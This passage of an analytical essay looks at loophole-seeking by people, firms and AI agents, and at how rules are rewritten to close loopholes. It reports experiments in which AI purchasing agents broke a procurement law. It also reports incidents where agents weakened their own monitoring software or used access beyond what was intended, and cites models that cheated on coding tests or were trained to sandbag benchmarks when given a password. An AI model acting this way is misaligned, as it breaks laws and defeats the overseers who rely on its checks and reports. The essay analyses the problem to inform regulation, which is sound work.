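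People usually save loopholes for situations that justify them. They are less likely to try one on their boss, and presumably less likely to bother over paper clips than over sports cars. The models didn't adjust to the situation in this way. Those that exploited the word "some" gave away one object whether they had 10 or 10,000, and regardless of its price. In stories about requests from a boss, a colleague or a subordinate, the relationship made no consistent difference.

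The researchers had told the models to keep as much as possible, so the experiment doesn't show that models are greedy. A model that gave one ring was putting its operator's instruction ahead of the user's obvious meaning. A saloon waiter who served the cheapest sandwich was doing much the same for his employer.

### Toner, fines and managers

The rules in these experiments came from a programmer or a user, whereas *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested a legal rule. Twelve models played a purchasing assistant in a company's chat system, and an employee asked for printer toner. The assistant's instructions stressed low cost and prompt delivery, but also mentioned a state regulation that required environmentally certified suppliers for purchases above $1,000. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and took a week to deliver, while the cheapest uncertified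 one charged $2,800 and took two days.

Okamoto and colleagues varied how firmly the instructions stated the rule and what they said about penalties. Across all combinations, compliance ranged from 43.5% for the worst model to 89.5% for the best. The table shows six of the twelve.

| Model | Firm wording, no fine mentioned | Firm wording, small fine | Neutral wording, no fine mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
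| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 34% | 40% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 48% | 32% |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 83% | 62% | 19% |

The small fine was $2,400, and the instructions said an audit was unlikely. The uncertified toner also saved $2,400, so breaking the rule would have paid unless detection was certain. That explains why an agent might break the rule, but not why Gemini followed it every time when the instructions mentioned no penalty. Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a well-known study of daycare centres, where parents picked up their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine, apparently because they treated it as a price. The comparison is plausible, but the instructions with the small fine also included the information that enforcement was weak, so the experiment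 can't separate the effect of the fine from the effect of that information. When the fine was large and an audit was likely, Gemini again followed the rule every time.

Models also treated other people's wishes as permission. When the instructions said that a manager had approved the use of any vendor, compliance with the state regulation fell to zero in 15 of 48 combinations of model and penalty. The manager's approval was a substitute for permission that only the state could give.

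An urgent deadline had an even larger effect. With neutral wording and the small fine, no model complied more than 9% of the time. Telling the models to obey all applicable laws whatever the user said brought Qwen's compliance back to 100%, but no other model's above 45%. The experiment's design may make this result look somewhat worse than it is. Certified suppliers needed at least a week, so an agent with a tight deadline could comply only by delivering late or declining to choose. The percentages exclude trials in which the agent named no vendor, so they don't show how often a model sensibly referred the problem to a person.

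Most of this was open rule-breaking, not gaming. In 96% of 6,743 violations, the agent mentioned the regulation before recommending something that violated it. Many agents that had broken the rules corrected themselves when the employee just asked them to double-check, while most that had complied kept their answer.

### Access taken for permission

AI developers' incident reports from 2026 describe similar mistakes in real use. In some cases, an agent treated a routine instruction to finish a job as permission for steps nobody had mentioned, such as weakening the software that monitored it. In others, an agent reached a system its developer had never meant it to enter and continued because nothing stopped it, as happened when misconfigured security tests gave Claude real internet access.

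A working password or an open connection is a proxy for permission. The two usually coincide, because administrators try to give access only to people who should have it. But they often grant more than a job needs, since working out the minimum for every task takes time. Human employees compensate by recognising that they may not be allowed to do everything their access makes possible. A cleaner whose key opens every office knows she isn't entitled to read the files.

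An agent may treat having access as having permission. Suppose someone asks an agent to free up space on a server, and its account can delete the backups. Deleting them completes the task, and every technical check allows it. The request and the access right together look like authorisation, but the person would have said no if the agent had asked.

It is often unclear, sometimes even to the developers, whether such an agent misjudged what it was allowed to do or pursued the task regardless. The purchasing experiment suggests that both happen. Some models seem to have treated a manager's word as sufficient permission, while others cited the rule and then weighed it against the price.

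### Speed, scale and intent

This matters even if an AI agent has no legal personality, because its actions will still either comply with the law or break it, as Kolt (2026) points out in *Superintelligence and Law*.

People need time or a lawyer to find a loophole, and the earlier arithmetic counts that search in s, the cost of the substitute. An agent that can write a program, run the tests and try again within minutes needs little time or money for the search, so small gaps in a rule that were never worth a lawyer's fee may become worth exploiting. Zhong and colleagues found a modest effect of this kind when they let models resubmit after a failure, which raised the average cheating rate on the conflicting repair tasks from 33% to 38%.

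Loopholes also spread gradually among people. Brooklyn's saloons reportedly took six months to become 800 hotels, and the box scheme for empty offices needed a company to sell it. Copies of a model start with the same tendencies, so thousands of firms could have purchasing assistants that respond to a small fine the same way from the first day. This uniformity helps regulators, because they can learn a good deal about the other copies by testing one, provided the copies work under similar instructions.

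Intent is harder to deal with. Judges deciding whether a substitute counts have often asked what someone was trying to achieve by, for example, ordering a sandwich or storing boxes in an office. But when a model learns a substitute, its developer may never have wanted that behaviour. The model may write out reasoning, as Claude did in the card game, but Choi and colleagues caution that this reasoning may not faithfully explain the model's behaviour.

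Suppose a carmaker let a learning system tune its engines, rewarded it for passing the laboratory test, and ended up with software that recognised when the car was on the test rollers. This software would meet Cockerill's requirement that a device objectively operate with the purpose of doing better in the test. She also required an intention, and it isn't obvious whose intention that would be.

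## Rewriting rules so that substitutes stop working

Even where a judge can't establish what anyone intended, the rule-maker can change the rule. In the earlier arithmetic, a substitute is expected to cost less than genuine compliance when s + q(v + F) < g, where s is the substitute's price, q is the chance of rejection, v + F is what the user would lose if rejected, and g is the cost of genuine compliance. A rule change has to alter at least one of these terms to stop substitutes from working, and most such changes also burden people who never used one.

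### Proxies that cost more to fake

A rule-maker can raise s by requiring something more expensive. When England lengthened the required occupation from six weeks to thirteen, storing worthless boxes became less profitable, but a landlord whose real tenant stays for two months also lost the new exemption from business rates.

Adding a second proxy can also raise s, but each new condition gives honest applicants another way to fail. If three independent conditions each wrongly exclude 5% of them, together they exclude about 14%.

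A rule-maker who wants proxies that are hard to fake needs to know how hard each one is to fake. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) measured this in Nairobi. Many Kenyans borrow from apps that set credit limits based on how they use their phones, and some borrowers learn which habits raise their limit. The researchers gave 1,557 people an app that recorded their calls, texts and other phone use. In some weeks the app paid them for a single behaviour, such as 12 shillings for each incoming call, and their responses showed how easily they could change that behaviour.

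In the model, changing a behaviour by Δ costs a person cΔ²/2, so someone who earns β per unit will change it by β/c. In US cents, c was about 0.035 for sending a text and 0.48 for making a call. An ordinary statistical rule for guessing income deducted 0.395 cents for each text sent, which gives the average person reason to send 11 fewer texts a week (0.395/0.035). A "strategy-robust" rule, which allowed for this response, cut the deduction to 0.107 cents, which gives reason to send only about three fewer. It barely changed the reward for calls, which are harder to manipulate.

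In the last stage, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, if the app guessed that they were, for example, high earners or intelligent. The researchers randomly assigned ordinary or robust rules and told some participants the formula. One formula, in the appendix to Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026), paid 200 shillings, minus 1 for every 10 texts sent and 1 for every 10 evening texts, plus 5 for every 10 calls made. Participants could also move sliders to see what different behaviour would earn.

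When people knew the formula, the robust rules had a typical error of $4.13, 11% smaller than the $4.64 for ordinary rules. Disclosing an ordinary rule increased its error by 23%, while disclosing a robust rule instead limited the increase to 9.3%. For the income rule alone, the difference between the two methods was not statistically significant. The robust rules were also slightly less accurate on people who had no reason to game them.

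Phone use predicted these traits only weakly, and financial regulations kept the researchers from making real loans, so the percentages may not carry over to lending. The title of the paper's 2020 version, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, overstates what the method does, since people could still game the robust rules, though less profitably.

Companies more often keep a formula secret and retrain it as people adapt. In one of the study's simulations, retraining never settled on a stable rule. Once people faked a behaviour, the next rule gave it little weight, so they stopped faking it. The behaviour then looked informative again, and the rule after that gave it more weight.

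### Sales made to reserve a name

American trademark law protects a name only if its owner uses it in trade, which keeps companies from hoarding names. Until 1989, an American company had to use a name before applying to register it, even if it was still preparing the product. Companies therefore made token sales, sometimes a single small shipment. Procter & Gamble's "minor brands" programme shipped a few dozen units of each reserved brand every year. In 1979, a federal judge refused to let the company use names from the programme to block a rival's products.

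In 1988 Congress redefined use as bona fide use in the ordinary course of trade, "not made merely to reserve a right in a mark". This good-faith clause raises q for a token sale. The same law also made genuine compliance easier by letting a company apply on the basis of a bona fide intention to use a name. If the company later registers the name, its priority dates from the application. It has six months to begin use after the trademark office allows the application, and can extend this to three years. A company preparing a launch no longer had much reason to stage a sale, which probably did as much to end the practice as the good-faith clause.

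Under the new route, the applicant's intention to sell must be in good faith, whereas before, the sale itself had to be. In 2015 the Federal Circuit upheld the rejection of a watch company's application for "iWatch" because the company had no credible evidence from around the time it applied to show that it planned to sell such a watch. Honest applicants can meet this test by keeping ordinary business records, but a small firm with an idea and no paperwork risks rejection.

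Trademark law also shifts the burden of proof. Three consecutive years without use count as evidence that the owner has abandoned the name, and the owner then has to produce evidence of use or of a plan to resume it. This helps a challenger who can see that a product isn't in the shops but can't see the owner's plans. The burden is easy to meet for an owner who already has the evidence, but much harder for an honest person who would have to prove a negative.

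Inspections check whether what an applicant says is true. Trademark owners must periodically swear that they still use the name on all the goods in their registration. In a pilot programme begun in 2012, the trademark office audited 500 registrations and asked for proof of use on some additional goods. In about half the audits, the owners couldn't verify everything they had claimed. The office made the audits permanent in 2017. New York's hotel inspections in 1905 similarly used visits instead of relying on applicants' statements. The trademark office, however, checks only a sample, which costs less and still gives every owner some chance of an audit.

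Applicants can respond to tighter rules by faking the evidence. The law professors Barton Beebe and Jeanne Fromer estimated that two-thirds of the clothing applications filed from China in 2017 that claimed existing use contained fraudulent evidence, such as doctored pictures of products. Chinese subsidies for foreign registrations and Amazon's benefits for brand owners also encouraged people to apply, so the 1988 reform isn't the only explanation.

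### Taking the emissions test outside

If an emissions test varies enough, software like Volkswagen's can't detect which drives are tests, and the easiest way to pass is to keep the emissions controls working on every drive.

Since September 2017, new car models in the EU have had to pass a test on public roads as well as one in the laboratory. The car carries portable instruments on a drive of 90 to 120 minutes, split into roughly equal distances in town, on rural roads and on motorways. Traffic and weather differ from one drive to the next.

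The laboratory limit for a diesel car is 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides (NOx) per kilometre. Regulators at first allowed 2.1 times as much on the road, or 168 milligrams, to give carmakers time to adapt and because the instruments used on the road are less precise. They cut the multiple to 1.43 for models introduced from 2020 and to 1.1 for those introduced from September 2023. Paris, Brussels and Madrid challenged the original allowance and won in 2018, but the EU's Court of Justice reversed that ruling in 2022 because the cities had no standing to sue.

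In 2014 the International Council on Clean Transportation published road measurements of 15 recent diesel cars, which on average emitted about seven times the NOx limit. In 2019 the German motoring club ADAC reported that the first diesels approved under the road test emitted about three-quarters less NOx than the previous generation.

That comparison can't isolate the effect of the road test. The EU introduced a more demanding laboratory test at the same time, carmakers had just watched Volkswagen pay billions, and German cities were threatening to ban older diesels. Still, one would expect on-road emissions to drop sharply if carmakers could no longer use the controls only in the laboratory.

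The road test also leaves out very cold weather, high mountains and extremely hard acceleration, so an engineer could still reduce the controls in those conditions. Because a carmaker could send a specially prepared car for approval, EU law has required national authorities since 2020 to test some cars already on sale. The European Commission can fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per car.

### Checking the harm itself

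A regulator can also check the result directly, for example by measuring street pollution or counting injuries. A substitute is then less useful, because passing the formal test no longer guarantees the benefit. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (He, 2026) compares such checks with other repairs in a computer simulation.

Eighty simulated firms choose repeatedly among seven strategies, from doing more than the law requires to breaking it openly. They learn by trial and error which strategies pay, and copy profitable rivals. The legal limit starts at 0.58 on a scale of risk, and a firm counts as near the boundary if its conduct is lawful and within 0.045 of the limit. The simulation ran 30 times under each of five regimes.

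| Regime | Share of firms near the boundary | Consumer harm | Rule changes (index) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous, fixed rules | 0.367 | 0.175 | 0 |
| Machine-readable, fixed rules | 0.411 | 0.202 | 0 |
| Machine-readable rules with regular updates | 0.409 | 0.194 | 0.244 |
| Machine-readable rules set by a learning regulator | 0.382 | 0.183 | 3.111 |
| Machine-readable rules with an anti-gaming design | 0.380 | 0.177 | 0.200 |

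Making the rules machine-readable raised the share of firms near the boundary from 36.7% to 41.1%. Updating those rules reduced harm a little but hardly changed how many firms clustered near the boundary, because many moved to the new one.

The anti-gaming design kept the updates. It also randomised which firms faced audits, without raising the expected number of audits, and let the regulator intervene when a delayed and imperfect measure of harm was high. It reduced harm by 0.025, or about 12%, compared with fixed machine-readable rules.

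He then removed the features one at a time. In this smaller set of runs, harm was 0.177 with the full design, 0.179 without randomised audits and 0.197 without the outcome check, so the outcome check accounted for most of the reduction in harm. Without either feature, raising the chance of an audit from 12% to 16% left harm at 0.196.

Even the full design only brought harm back to about its level under ambiguous rules. But the simulation may make ambiguous rules look better than they are, because it leaves out courts, legal advice and lawsuits, where many of the costs of such rules arise.

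All the data are synthetic. He chose the cost and harm of each strategy, and assumed that firms copy each other more readily when rules are machine-readable. The results show that these assumptions are enough to produce clustering, but not that real firms behave this way. The outcome check also depends on whether the regulator can observe harm fairly soon. It would be less effective for a drug whose side effects appear after twenty years, and a real regulator might blame a firm for harm it didn't cause.

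### A rule against devices

A general anti-avoidance rule raises q for every substitute, including those nobody has invented yet. American merger law has such a rule. Companies must report large acquisitions to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department, then wait 30 days before closing the deal. Under 16 CFR 801.90, the agencies disregard any transaction or device used "for the purpose of avoiding the obligation to comply" and apply the law to the substance of the deal.

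The rule reproduced in LegalFix's *Transactions or devices for avoidance* includes an example in which a company sells twenty hardware stores. The buyer and seller sign five contracts for four stores each, at $12 million a contract, and complete them on five successive days. Each contract is too small to report on its own, but the rule treats the five as one $60 million sale, which the companies must report.

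Enforcement has been sporadic, according to HSF Kramer's *When Is a Transaction That Avoids HSR a Transaction for Avoidance* (2026). In 1988 the government sued investors, including Donald Trump, who had allegedly kept their own holdings under the threshold by having an investment bank buy shares for them. Trump settled for $750,000. In 2016 Toshiba needed money from the sale of its medical business before its financial year ended on March 31, too soon to get clearance. Canon paid $6.1 billion for options and a single non-voting share, while a specially created company held the voting shares until the review was over. The two companies later paid penalties of $2.5 million each, together less than a tenth of 1% of the price, so a seller in Toshiba's position might have gone ahead even if it had expected the fine.

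The largest penalty came in July 2026, when Edwards Lifesciences agreed to pay $10 million and Genesis MedTech $2 million over a 2024 deal. Both denied wrongdoing. Edwards had bought JC Medical, which was testing a heart valve device, from Genesis for $115 million plus possible later payments, when the reporting threshold was $119.5 million. According to the FTC, Edwards also agreed to invest $25 million in Genesis as part of the deal, bringing the total to at least $140 million. Debevoise's *Record Fines of $12 Million for Avoiding HSR Filings* (2026) reports that Genesis had valued JC Medical at about $125–150 million. Proskauer quotes an Edwards message from the complaint that described the acquisition as "below the threshold! Intentional". A day after buying JC Medical, Edwards tried to buy JC Medical's only competitor.

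That message might not have been enough by itself. HSF Kramer argues that companies may deliberately set a price just under the threshold, because the buyer then really has acquired less than the reportable amount. FTC staff use a test that seems stricter, based on whether the benefit behind a deal's structure comes from avoiding or delaying the filing. Read literally, this test would also catch a deliberately low price. The two views are consistent only if a real price cut isn't a "device". On the government's account, Edwards hadn't made a real cut, because the seller got the difference back as an investment.

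### Repairs for AI rules

Yew and colleagues recommend several of these repairs for the EU's AI Act. Lawmakers could state, in amendments or perhaps in technical standards, that adding a person or ordinary software to an AI system doesn't take it outside the Act. Standards could also specify what a developer must release to qualify as open source. This would add conditions to the proxy, with the usual risk of excluding some honest projects.

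They also suggest requiring independent assessors to judge risks, since companies now do much of their own classification. This kind of inspection needs competent inspectors, and the Act's preamble says that third-party assessment should stay limited for now because certifiers lack experience. They recommend a standard way to count computation when training is spread across many machines. Without one, a developer could plausibly say it didn't know it had crossed the threshold.

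The Commission's power to designate a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations is the closest thing in the Act to a general anti-avoidance rule. Unlike the merger rule, it depends on what the model can do, not on why the developer stayed under the threshold. Officials therefore don't need an incriminating message to use it, and it also covers a developer who stayed under the threshold through better training methods.

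But benchmark results are among the factors that count, so a developer could choose tests on which its model looks weak, or train the model to underperform. Yew and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained models to change their benchmark performance when a prompt contained a password. A regulator could choose the tests itself, keep the questions unpublished and vary them, as the road test varies the drive. He adds that randomness should decide what gets reviewed but should not hide what the law requires. The regulator can fairly keep the questions secret, but it should tell developers which abilities would put a model in the stricter class.

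Checking outcomes could strengthen rules on human sign-off. An insurance regulator could send a random sample of denied claims, with the patients' files, to outside doctors. If they overturned many of the denials, the insurer's signatures would give little assurance that its denials were right, however long its doctors had spent on each claim.

Making genuine compliance easier can also reduce cheating by software. In the experiment with impossible coding tests, GPT-5 cheated on far fewer repair tasks once it could stop and flag the problem for a person. Similarly, companies had less reason to stage token sales once they could apply to register a name before using it.

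### Reasons to leave a rule alone

Anti-avoidance rules make the law less predictable. HSF Kramer compares the merger rule to a judge's remark about obscenity, "I know it when I see it". Officials can reduce the uncertainty by publishing advice, but they can also withdraw it. In 2003 FTC staff advised that special dividends, which a company can pay out before it is sold to reduce its price, never counted as avoidance devices. The FTC's *Seeing the Whole Picture on Avoidance Devices* explains that they later withdrew this advice. In Britain, officials must seek an independent panel's opinion before they use the general anti-avoidance rule for tax. This limits their discretion but adds delay.

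Repairs can also cost more than the gaming they prevent. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a permit, 20 of them use a substitute, and a new check costs each honest applicant $500. If the check stops all 20, the 980 honest applicants pay $490,000 in total, or $24,500 per substitute. That may be worth paying for a permit to store explosives but not for one to put tables on a pavement. Yew and colleagues add that loopholes sometimes lead to useful innovation.

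People may also move to something the repaired rule doesn't cover. In December 2025 Nvidia paid $20 billion for a non-exclusive licence to the technology of Groq, an AI chipmaker, and hired Groq's chief executive and core engineers. The FTC's merger office has long held that such a licence isn't an asset for reporting purposes, and hiring people isn't an acquisition, so the companies filed nothing. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal suggested the deal might have broken the anti-avoidance rule.

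HSF Kramer disagrees, because the deal had real economic effects and no hidden second step. Groq still operates and can license the same technology to others. The senators had already pointed out, however, that a licence from Groq is worth less to anyone else once its engineers have left. Both points seem right and suggest that the gap is in the list of reportable transactions, not in the anti-avoidance rule.

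Mayer Brown's *Substance Over Form* (2026) describes a broader effort by the agencies to close gaps involving such hiring deals and convertible securities. If companies had to report every licence combined with a few hires, many ordinary business deals would have to wait for review. A narrower rule might cover only deals above a certain price in which most of the senior engineers leave, but companies could then hire just under half of them. The agencies can already challenge deals that nobody had to report, so they can leave some gaps in the filing rule, but breaking up companies after they combine is much harder than stopping them beforehand.
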